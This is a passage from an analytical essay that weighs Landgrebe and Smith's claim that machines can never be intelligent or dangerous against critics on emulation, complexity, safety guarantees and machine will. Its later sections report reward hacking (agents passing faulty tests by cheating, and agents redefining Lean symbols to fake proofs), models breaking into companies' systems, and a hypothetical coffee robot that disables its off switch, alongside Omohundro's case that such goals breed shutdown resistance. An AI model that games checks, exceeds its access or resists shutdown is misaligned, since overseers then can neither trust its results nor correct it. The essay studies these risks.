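The safety conclusion depends on step 3. The claims about complexity show, at most, that nobody will build an intelligent machine by modelling a brain. To conclude that nobody will build a dangerous one, Landgrebe and Smith also have to show that there is no other way. Rapaport compares them to someone who says that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The second claim is true, but the first is false because rockets can reach the moon. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977 that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly.

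Rapaport's objection rests on a distinction between simulation and emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by whatever method. It emulates the other if it also goes through the same internal steps. A pocket calculator simulates a schoolchild doing long multiplication but does not emulate the child. Rapaport says most AI researchers want only to simulate thinking, not to emulate it or to reproduce everything else a brain does.

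Landgrebe and Smith have an argument for "only". They claim to have considered the alternatives, including several that Bostrom proposed. They say that even a type of device not yet invented would be a logic system, and so could not have intelligence, which they consider a capability of complex systems. This argument relies on the claim that only a complex system can do what intelligent animals do, rather than on the difficulty of copying brains. Rapaport replies that AI research exists partly to find out whether that claim is true. He also notes that the book moves from "brain" to "neurocognitive system" to "intelligence" as if they were the same thing.

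Landgrebe's own remark to Dormehl that today's neural networks "have nothing to do with the way the brain works" weakens step 3. Most neuroscientists would put it less strongly, but if he is right, companies have built their systems without a model of the brain. A proof that nobody can model the brain would then not limit what those systems can do.

Some defenders of AGI do rely on emulation. They argue that a brain is a physical system and that a computer can in principle simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this would require the exact starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which they exchange energy, and that nobody can obtain it. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to copy a brain particle by particle. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would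 not help, because it would reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a living brain also follows one path and has no such predictive model, and they call it intelligent.

### What "cannot" means

Rapaport finds two claims mixed together in step 4, that no mathematical methods for modelling complex systems are currently known and that there could never be any. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim and say they mean it, comparing their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith give no such derivation. Rapaport points out that they often write of "any existing form of mathematics" or "any known type" of model.

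Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new kinds of model, but say that modelling complex systems would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg ruled this out. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He is right that the book contains no proof of impossibility. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because a perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, whereas no known law forbids AGI. However, this is no reason to expect the new mathematics soon. If emulation were the only way to build a dangerous machine, a gap in mathematics that might last for centuries would be nearly as reassuring as a proof.

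Rapaport's other objection matters more for safety. He argues that a useful model has to leave things out. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas, and would only be distracted by the position of every atom. People also act on partial models of the world and make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks having fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be enough. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate how inadequate models fail with a machine that asks a routine question when someone is crying for help, and one that cannot understand a pun. Rapaport notes that people sometimes fail in these ways too, and adds in passing that an AGI with both faults might still rule the world.

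### Hurricanes and drum machines

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) grants much more in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, accepting for the sake of argument that brains are complex systems and that nobody can model such systems adequately. He objects that "emulating the brain" can mean either building a copy that does exactly what one particular brain would do or producing another member of the kind "human-level intelligence".

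Forecasters usually cannot say more than a few hours ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can generate a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do. In the same way, it may be impossible to build a copy of Simon that would make every hard choice as he would, which would be bad news for anyone who hopes to live on as software. But that would not stop engineers from building a different system that is as intelligent as he is. Artificial neural networks are unpredictable in the same way as living brains. Nobody can copy a network's behaviour without its exact parameters, because a slightly stronger connection between two of its units could tip one decision and change everything that follows.

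Simon's other example is the SP-1200, a drum machine of the 1980s that placed its beats on a fixed grid and so lost the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. The Wu-Tang Clan and Pete Rock still made music with it. A sceptic who claimed that nobody could do so unless the machine replicated a drummer perfectly would have had to show that the lost variations are what makes drumming music. Landgrebe and Smith would likewise have to show that whatever a computer fails to replicate in the brain is what makes the brain intelligent.

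Simon admits that this shows only that the argument from emulation does not rule out human-level intelligence in a computer. Landgrebe and Smith could also say that the hurricane is too easy a case. Meteorologists have good equations for air and water, from which a computer can produce a typical storm, whereas nobody has equations for intelligence. But engineers do not need such equations to train a neural network, just as they did not need a mathematical theory of English to train language models to write it.

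Landgrebe and Smith might still show that computers lack something essential if people do things that no computation could do. Simon finds such an argument in their work and calls it the coping argument. On this argument, people get by in a world full of complex systems, a computer could do so only by modelling those systems adequately, and adequate models are impossible, so the brain is not a computer. Simon asks what "coping" means here. Nobody can calculate whether it will rain on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so a sensible traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. People do not cope if coping means controlling these systems as well as someone with an adequate model could. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer can do that too.

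To outmanoeuvre people in a takeover, a machine would therefore only have to cope with uncertainty a little better than they do, since people cannot predict the weather, the markets or an election months ahead either.

### Partial models

Landgrebe and Smith replied to both critics in 2024. They told Rapaport that their argument does not rely on the premise he attacks, that only a perfect emulation would do. They argued that human mathematics cannot model any complex system, not even the one that allows a foraging parrot to master a new situation at the first attempt, so we have no idea how to emulate the mind "at any level of exactness".

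Their complaint is fair, because their definition of an adequate model allows for errors that do not matter to its purpose, so Rapaport is wrong to treat "adequate" as meaning "perfect". His mistake is understandable, since they also write that inexact predictions are insufficient for an AGI that is to replace people at complex tasks in natural environments. But if adequacy depends on the purpose, then whether an adequate model is impossible also depends on the purpose. A model of human behaviour might be inadequate for replacing a nurse or a diplomat but adequate for writing an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password.

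"At any level of exactness" is also hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's other statements. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they wrote that machines can create partial emulations of the human mind, much as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. They now describe language models as partial models of a complex system, good at producing mostly correct syntax. Presumably they mean that no model captures intelligence as a whole. That may be true, but a weather forecast is good enough to plan a harvest or a military landing. Whether machines are dangerous depends on which parts of human ability they can reproduce or surpass, and an argument that they cannot reproduce all of it does not settle which parts those are.

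Landgrebe and Smith's reply to Simon mostly concerns the coping argument. They say that the argument is not theirs, agree that it has a flaw, and recommend giving up the view that the brain is a computer. They do not discuss the hurricane or the drum machine. Their closest point is that a machine whose output resembles that of a complex system is not itself a complex system, and they give ChatGPT as an example. Simon can agree, because he defends the possibility of a machine as intelligent as a person, whether or not it is as complex.

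### More capable but not more intelligent

In the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith grant that AlphaGo is "certainly more capable at playing Go than human beings". They deny that it is more intelligent, because it cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not encountered before. This is a reasonable use of "intelligent" and resembles Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to learn. But it means a machine can be more capable than people without being more intelligent, so the thesis about the mind does not by itself establish the conclusion about safety.

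If a machine outdid people at every task on Carlsmith's list, Landgrebe and Smith could still call it more capable but not more intelligent. They might be right, but people who opposed the machine would still lose to it, as Go players lose to AlphaGo.

One way Landgrebe and Smith can keep the conclusion that machines will not take over is to say that a machine without a will would never try to take power, however capable it was. This is how they answer Simon, who suggests that some computational intelligence might do better than people at tasks that involve seeking power, as people do better than chimpanzees. The strength of this argument does not depend on whether the brain can be emulated. It also does not rule out misuse. Smith told Dormehl that we can still be afraid of machines, as we can be afraid of guns, because people with evil ends may control them.

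They could instead say that machines will outdo people only in narrow fields. According to Smith, machine learning can beat humans "in certain completely rule-determined confined settings", but cannot discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment. If all the tasks that bring power take place in open environments, no machine will surpass people at them. But this, like the Dreyfusian version of the argument, is a forecast about performance, and it no longer follows from the fact that nobody can write down equations for a brain.

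AI risk researchers have published very few direct replies to the book. When someone asked for a good review or rebuttal on an online forum where many of them write, the only answer was a link to a book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The most detailed criticism has come from philosophers and computer scientists, including Rapaport, who says he has no stake in defending the singularity. Risk researchers may have replied so little because capability differs from intelligence, and a researcher who worries about what machines can do has little reason to dispute whether they emulate a mind. As a result, the people best placed to defend step 3's alternatives have hardly tested them against the arguments of Landgrebe and Smith, two of AGI's most determined critics.

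### Solving a problem that nobody had solved

Landgrebe and Smith call AlphaGo unintelligent because they think it cannot deal with novelty, and they extend this criticism to other systems. Their best example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It does very well on relatives of known proteins and worse on families in which nobody has yet determined a structure. They wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material. They predict that careful enough tests will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

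Taken literally, this prediction has already failed. Landgrebe and Smith themselves point out that after a few exchanges, a conversation could go in more ways than there are stars in the galaxy. So most long conversations with a chatbot must contain sequences that were never in its training data, and chatbots handle many of them well. The prediction is more interesting if it is about problems that need new solutions.

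Ordinary benchmarks are a poor test of that, as Landgrebe and Smith explain. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official answers from memory, which made them look better than they were. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such findings do not prove their thesis, since flaws in a benchmark are not evidence of what models can or cannot do. An open problem in mathematics is a better test, because there is no existing answer for a model to have memorised.

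A result of this kind appeared four days before their paper. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two hypotheses on which computer scientists had based much of the theory of what makes problems hard. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Decades of work had produced only improvements too small to change these exponents, and the hypotheses were that no method could lower them. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

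This has no practical effect yet. For a million numbers, the lower exponent saves about 1 per cent of the steps, and the algorithm has hidden constant factors that the authors call enormous. The result matters because researchers had shown many other problems to be hard by assuming that these two were, and some of those problems now have faster algorithms too.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. It computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. The full product has N<sup>2</sup> entries, but 3SUM and APSP can both be reduced to problems that need only about N<sup>2</sup>/√D of them. Computing each of those entries separately takes about D steps, or N<sup>2</sup>√D steps in total. The best earlier alternative was to compute the whole product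 in slightly more than N<sup>2</sup> steps. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which splits the multiplication into a tree of smaller and smaller ones. Claude's algorithm follows only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. Each entry needs one branch end of its own but shares the rest with many others, so the algorithm can skip most of the tree. The final version takes about N<sup>2</sup>/D<sup>0.063</sup> steps, fewer than it would take to write down the full product.

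Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. They simplified and strengthened Claude's proof and worked out further consequences, and Claude checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that in July of the same year an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about reversing polynomial functions that had been open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

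The claim that AI cannot find new solutions to problems it has not met before is therefore false, at least in mathematics. A defender of the claim could say that Claude only recombined old ideas, and some evidence supports this. Vassilevska Williams had suggested the general approach to students years earlier, and one of them, Shyan Akmal, had written up their unsuccessful attempts by March 2023. After the discovery, Vassilevska Williams gave these notes to two Claude models that were already public, together with Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating some related conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and after a second prompt they got most of the way to the 3SUM result. Without the notes, each model failed in all three attempts. Vassilevska Williams concluded that Claude could find the proof only because of the field's earlier work and intuitions.

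But human mathematicians also start from earlier work, and in this case the people who had the idea did not find the identity that makes it work. Landgrebe and Smith could also appeal to Scheler's definition of intelligence, which requires a solution to come suddenly and without trial and error. Claude may not have met that standard, but neither did Akmal and Vassilevska Williams when they tried one identity after another. Landgrebe and Smith could also credit Claude's makers, as they credit AlphaGo's play to its engineers and Cologne Cathedral to its builders. But a new way to break into a power grid would be just as harmful if the programmers deserved the credit for it.

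Landgrebe and Smith have a better defence in Smith's remark about rule-determined settings. Like Go, 3SUM has fixed rules and a result that a computer can check. Their examples of what machines will never do are looking after young children in a playground and silencing a heckler with a witty reply, where the situation changes constantly and nobody can list the rules. Claude's discovery is little evidence about either. The safety conclusion then depends on how much the activities that bring power resemble proofs rather than these tasks. Breaking into a computer network is in some ways like a proof, because the attacker can try many approaches and see at once which worked, while winning over a hostile crowd is more like looking after the children or answering the heckler.

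## Whether the same argument shows that AI cannot be made safe

Landgrebe and Smith find complexity reassuring, because they think it stops people from building a mind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader of that blog suggests a more worrying interpretation. On this reading, the argument counts against AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, and leaves AI itself possible. The reviewer points out that people build things they don't understand all the time. If intelligent systems are complex, they will "forever defy attempts at formal safety guarantees". The reviewer offers this half in play, as a hidden message of the book, but it can be set out as a serious argument:

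1. People can create a complex system without an adequate model of it.
2. Advanced AI systems will be complex systems.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.
4. Without an adequate model of a system, nobody can guarantee that it is safe.
5. So people may create advanced AI, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe.

Landgrebe and Smith dispute step 2, but they supply step 3 themselves. They also conceded step 1, if only as a joke, when they wrote in 2024 that people can create intelligence without mathematics by having children. Parents have no model of a child's brain, and they cannot guarantee how the child will turn out.

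### What counts as a machine

Landgrebe and Smith regard a machine as a logic system that people plan and build to behave in an intended way. They accept that a language model with billions of parameters is complicated, but they think it is not complex, because it is one very long equation. If they are right, making AI safe is an ordinary engineering problem.

Schulz and Hastings argue in *What is a machine?* that this picture of machines is too narrow. They take it to mean that engineers know and intend a machine's outputs and can predict its behaviour from a mathematical model. An intelligent system would almost by definition fail that test, but that would not show that nobody could create one. They imagine a civilisation of inorganic beings that manufactures self-copying microbes, some of which reach Earth in frozen matter and evolve into humans. If a machine's evolved descendants are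 also machines, humans in this scenario would be machines, and machines would already rule the world.

Landgrebe and Smith dismiss this as close to science fiction and deny that they defined machines in that way. They say that machines do not always behave as intended, and that engineers sometimes have to rely on tests because they lack a mathematical model, as with the friction of tyres. They add that a nuclear reactor is a logic system but becomes a complex system when it gets out of control. These points are sensible, but they weaken the defence, because if a machine can depart from its makers' intentions and become complex in doing so, it is not safe just because it started as a logic system.

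The microbes prove little about AI, because Landgrebe and Smith can reply that anything that evolved is no longer a machine, and the dispute is then only about the meaning of "machine". Neural networks are a better example because nobody plans their individual connections. Landgrebe himself has said that the way researchers choose the networks' data and designs is like alchemy.

In a review of the book for Philosophie.ch, Simon argues that neural networks show several of the seven features of complex systems, especially during training. Their parameters evolve. Training is non-ergodic, because a run can get stuck in a solution that every small change makes worse. Training can also be chaotic, or nearly so, when a run passes along the border between two such solutions.

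Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested the claim about chaos. They trained a network partway, made two copies, changed one slightly, and then trained both on the same data with the same random choices. Changing a single connection early in training reliably made the copies diverge. To check that the difference was more than superficial, they averaged the two finished networks in various proportions, and the mixtures performed worse than either network. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also describes an early chaotic phase followed by a stable one.

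This supports Simon only in part. The sensitivity fades quickly, the copies do not move apart exponentially as in textbook chaos, and networks that have already had general training are far more stable. Kwok and colleagues also trained the networks until their performance was about equal, so two runs can differ in detail and still do the task about equally well. Landgrebe and Smith can also reply that a finished model's parameters are usually fixed, whatever happened in training.

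### Rules, predictions and proofs

Even a very simple system can surprise its designer, so whether a machine counts as complex matters less than it seems. Knowing a program's rules, predicting what it will do without running it, and proving that it will never do harm are three different things. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, shows the difference.

The game takes place on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead.

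Some patterns are easy to predict. A row of three live cells turns into a column and then back into a row, so after a million steps it will be a row again. But the "R-pentomino", which has only five live cells, takes 1,103 steps to settle down. By then it has 116 live cells and has sent out six "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. People found this out by running the game. Conway, who had chosen the rules, conjectured that no pattern could grow for ever, and offered $50 to anyone who settled the question by the end of 1970. A team at MIT proved him wrong that November and won the prize with a pattern that releases a new glider every 30 steps.

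Suppose "harm" means the appearance of a particular pattern in Conway's Game of Life. One can build a working computer inside the game, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. It follows that no method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the harmful one will ever appear. Proofs about particular starting patterns are still possible. For example, a square block of four live cells on an otherwise empty grid will never change, because each live cell has three live neighbours, enough to survive, and no dead cell has the three it would need to become live.

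Proving that a system is safe does not require predicting what it will do. Nothing in the Game of Life can spread faster than one cell per step, so a cell 2,000 cells away from the R-pentomino will stay dead for the first 1,999 steps, whatever the pattern does. Engineers can sometimes limit a real system in the same way without knowing what it will compute, for instance by keeping a computer off every network. Such limits are harder to prove outside a game, because they depend on hardware and people.

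Landgrebe and Smith define logic systems as predictable, and the Game of Life should be one if anything is. They could say that running the game is a way of predicting it. Running an AI system in advance means testing it, and a test shows only what the system does with the inputs the testers tried. By Landgrebe and Smith's own account, good test results don't guarantee good performance on new cases from a different distribution. In their latest paper, they also say they are confident that nobody can design a test of reliability under such changes that does not itself become a target for developers to optimise. They mean this as an argument against AGI, but it applies equally to a test meant to show that a system is harmless.

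The reviewer's argument therefore doesn't need step 2. Even if an AI system is a logic system, it may still act in a complex world, among people and other AI systems, and nobody has an adequate model of that world.

### Cheating that nobody intended

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments to study what happens when AI agents work among other agents. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could cheat by writing code that gave that answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

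When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then let agents see their teammates' code, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, against 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An apparently harmless sentence in the instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, also led 30 of 68 agents to cheat although they had seen no cheating. Catching cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

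Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where the honest agents Vaid planted stayed silent, 30 per cent of the others were cheating after three rounds.

No designer intended this, and testing one agent at a time would have missed most of it. The models were finished products with fixed parameters, so calling each of them a logic system does not help much. But the result is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.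 When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Cheating can also start without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind study in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures with the proof assistant Lean. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true while its text stayed the same. The platform put every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The case also shows a weakness of formal guarantees, because Lean had correctly checked proofs of the wrong statements. A proof that an AI system will never do harm would likewise be only as good as its formal definition of harm.

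Behaviour that nobody intended may still be predictable. Vaid expected cheats to spread once the system accepted them, because psychological research shows that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. Vaid also found that warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater's code, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests.

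### Safety without proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than people, even if they know its goals. His proof does not depend on Landgrebe and Smith's theory of complexity. If a person could predict all the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent.

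This argument rules out only complete prediction. A person can predict whether a system will do one particular thing without being as intelligent as the system. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but did know that it would try to win. Such predictions are useful, but they do not keep the opponent from losing.

Yampolskiy also cites two results about programs in general. The first is Rice's theorem, which shows that no method can decide for every program whether it will show a given behaviour. But engineers do not need to check every possible program, and they can write some programs so that a proof is possible. The second is the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*,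 argues that this makes prediction impossible only at the highest standard of precision. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, give examples from cellular automata, grid programs of the same family as the Game of Life. By grouping cells into larger units, they found simpler rules that describe the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible programs and ignore the details.

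*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and it lists unpredictability among several impossibility results for AI safety. Yampolskiy accepts, however, that statistical prediction remains possible, and concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe but that "we can still strive for Safer AI".

Step 4 of the reviewer's argument is therefore true of guarantees, but people rarely demand guarantees. They trust tyres because tests and long experience show that tyres seldom fail. Testing can support similar trust in an AI system, within limits. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A system that performs a million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times daily. This might be acceptable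 for spelling mistakes, but not for errors that could kill thousands of people. The calculation also assumes that real tasks resemble the tests, which Landgrebe and Smith dispute.

Anyone who replies to Landgrebe and Smith that partial models are good enough to build powerful AI should accept that partial models can also help make it safer. But they may help less with safety. Developers trying to build powerful AI can test many designs and keep one that works, whereas a single safety failure could cause a catastrophe and might leave no second attempt. This is a good reason to worry about powerful systems that people only partly understand, but it does not show that such a system would seek power. Landgrebe and Smith think no system ever could, because seeking power requires a will.

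## The claim that a machine cannot have a will

*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* ends by suggesting that machines might outdo people at seeking power. Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that a very capable machine would be no threat by itself if it never tried to achieve anything of its own. They granted that computers, like chimpanzees, can do better than people at many tasks, but said that seeking power requires a will, which chimpanzees have and computers can never have.

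In this version of the argument, the capacity that a takeover requires and machines lack is the will. No achievement in mathematics or programming could refute it, because it is not a prediction about how well machines will perform.

### Why Landgrebe and Smith deny machines a will

They do not use "will" to mean free will. Smith told Dormehl that people certainly have intentions and goals, but that nobody knows whether their will is free, because that depends on the physics of the brain.

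Landgrebe and Smith, in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, give two reasons why no machine could have a will. The first is that every AI system is an algorithm, every algorithm is a piece of mathematics, and nobody can model the will mathematically. The second is that a will could not arise unplanned through "machine evolution", because people can neither create an environment that mimics biological evolution nor emulate the hominids in which human intelligence evolved.

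Both reasons rest on the book's contrast between living and non-living systems that use energy (quoted in Hawley 2022, *WHiP-The Philosophers*). Organisms make their own energy-storing molecules, which allows them to survive and reproduce. A machine needs an outside energy supply, and its use of energy does not lead it to survive or reproduce. A refrigerator, for example, runs on electricity but does nothing to maintain its supply.

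Landgrebe and Smith then argue that an AI system without a will has no autonomy and so remains an extension of human intentions. In their view, such a system could not start a fight, take up a hobby or form a plan to enslave humanity. In the second edition, they propose renaming "AI ethics" the "ethics of human uses of AI". Smith told Dormehl that a machine without a will cannot have an evil will, so there is nothing to fear except the people who use it.

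The first reason repeats the emulation argument and has the same weakness, since developers can train a network to do things for which they have no equations. The second reason is meant to address that weakness, but it assumes that a will can only arise the way the human one did. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that crows pursue goals intelligently, and the ancestors of crows and humans split more than 300 million years ago. They can correctly answer that crows are also products of biological evolution, but this only shows where the known examples came from.

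### Searle on real and apparent motives

The philosopher John Searle reached the same conclusion from a theory of consciousness. He was known for the "Chinese room", a 1980 thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), he applied this to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that a person who adds two numbers in their head is really adding, whatever anyone else thinks, whereas a pocket calculator only undergoes electrical changes that people interpret as adding. Searle thought that a computer's "motives" likewise exist only in people's interpretation of it, so a superintelligent computer would have "no intelligence, no motivation,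 no autonomy, and no agency".

Searle anticipated the objection that behaviour might be enough. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his answer. Searle agreed that nobody need care whether a computer is conscious when it flies aircraft or wins at chess. But he argued that if the worry is about a machine with malicious motives, the malice has to be real, and it cannot be real without consciousness.

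Lynne Rudder Baker had made a related argument long before, in *Why Computers Can't Act*. She argues that an agent must be able to form intentions, which requires a first-person perspective that nothing else can replace. Computers lack this perspective, so she concludes that they cannot act. A shopper who sees an open bag on a security screen gains this perspective on realising that the bag is their own, and can then think "my bag" and close it.

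Suppose Baker is right and a computer program empties someone's bank account. The program has not acted, strictly speaking, and perhaps nobody has, but the money is still gone. Searle made a similar concession about killing. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes him as saying one can easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. Those robots would have no beliefs or desires, yet they would be deadly. But Searle thought that machines without real motives would never set out to kill *on their own*, and this is the point that needs an argument.

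### Steering without wanting

Hibbard, a computer scientist, says that Searle is wrong because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google had to design safety into its self-driving cars even though nobody thought the cars were malicious. Computers that ran the world economy and kept everyone company would be much more dangerous than those cars, whether or not they were conscious.

MIRI contrasts two stories about how machines could turn against people. In the first, which it attributes to films, an AI grows more intelligent and therefore more human, acquires pride or resentment, and rebels. In the second, closer to Bostrom's account, developers make an AI better and better at planning and at testing predictions because these abilities are useful. The AI carries out whichever actions its planning ranks highest, and some of these treat people as competitors or as a source of materials.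 Bostrom thinks a machine could have real intentions, but he says this is irrelevant to his argument.

Stuart Russell, in a line MIRI also quotes, says the concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision here is one with high expected utility. For each possible action, the system multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability given that action, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. The designer supplies the values, and problems arise when the designer leaves something out. Suppose a system has £100 to divide between a factory's production and its pollution filters, and its objective counts only production. It will spend nothing on filters. More generally, Russell argues that a system often pushes whatever its objective ignores to an extreme, even when people care about it a great deal.

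"Will" can mean two things. In a demanding sense, a being has a will only if it really cares about something, is conscious, or forms intentions from a first-person perspective. In a modest sense, a system has a will if it chooses actions for their predicted results and changes course when something blocks it. If Landgrebe and Smith mean the demanding sense, they may be right that machines have no will, but they have not shown that a takeover requires one. If they mean the modest sense, a takeover of the kind Carlsmith describes does require a will, but chess programs already have one.

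They could reply that this modest will is borrowed from people. According to a University at Buffalo press release, they say that every AI application rests on human intentions, including the intention to produce random outputs. But that example undermines the reply, because someone who throws a die intends to get a number, but not a six in particular. Similarly, a company that trains a model intends it to complete tasks but need not intend, or even foresee, how it does so. The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated although their instructions forbade it, and in 2026 several models pursued their tasks so recklessly that they broke into real companies' systems. People started all of these systems on purpose, which matters for deciding who is to blame, but their intentions did not prevent results that nobody wanted.

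Another objection is that this reply assumes its conclusion in its definition of intelligence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone and define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The objection is partly fair. A weather model predicts storms but does not steer them, so the first ability can exist without the second, and only evidence can show that a given system has both. There is plenty of evidence that today's AI agents do, since they carry out software tasks that take people many hours and change their approach when a step fails. But steering towards a finished program is not the same as steering towards power. Chess programs steer towards a win but do not resist being switched off, because they calculate only what happens on the board.

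### Horns, instincts and coffee

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that being intelligent would not make machines want to dominate, because intelligence on its own produces no such wish, any more than horns do. People confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, they said, because the two went together in human evolution. Our ancestors were often violent primates who lived in groups, and clever ones could use their intelligence to rise in rank and leave more offspring. AI systems never had to compete for survival in this way, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one.

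Unlike Searle, Zador and LeCun do not rely on a theory of consciousness, and they accept that machines may become more intelligent than people. They are probably right that an AI would not inherit primate emotions. In an online debate about the article, Russell replied that an AI would not need them. He imagined a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, but the robot can prevent this.

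Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee, and the chance that someone switches it off on the way is 1 in 1,000. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.999. If it disables the switch first, its expected reward is 1, so it disables the switch. It does this without a survival instinct or a wish for power, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off.

LeCun replied that the motive disappears once the coffee has arrived, that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective, and that designers could add more whenever they saw bad behaviour. The example partly supports him. With a penalty of 0.01 for disabling the switch, the robot scores 0.999 for leaving it alone and 0.99 for disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. But if the chance of being switched off rises to 1 in 50, leaving the switch alone scores only 0.98, and the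 robot disables it. The designers also have to penalise locking the door, hiding, and telling the person that the switch is broken. A capable robot may find other ways of staying on, and adding penalties afterwards works only if the first failure is small enough to correct.

By this stage LeCun and Russell disagree about how hard it is to write a safe objective. Neither thinks the robot must want to live before it can be dangerous.

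### Why different goals favour the same means

The coffee robot illustrates instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro argued for this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which starts with a seemingly harmless robot that plays chess. If the robot plans in the real world and cares only about winning games, it has reason to avoid being switched off, to get more computing power and to stop people from changing its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

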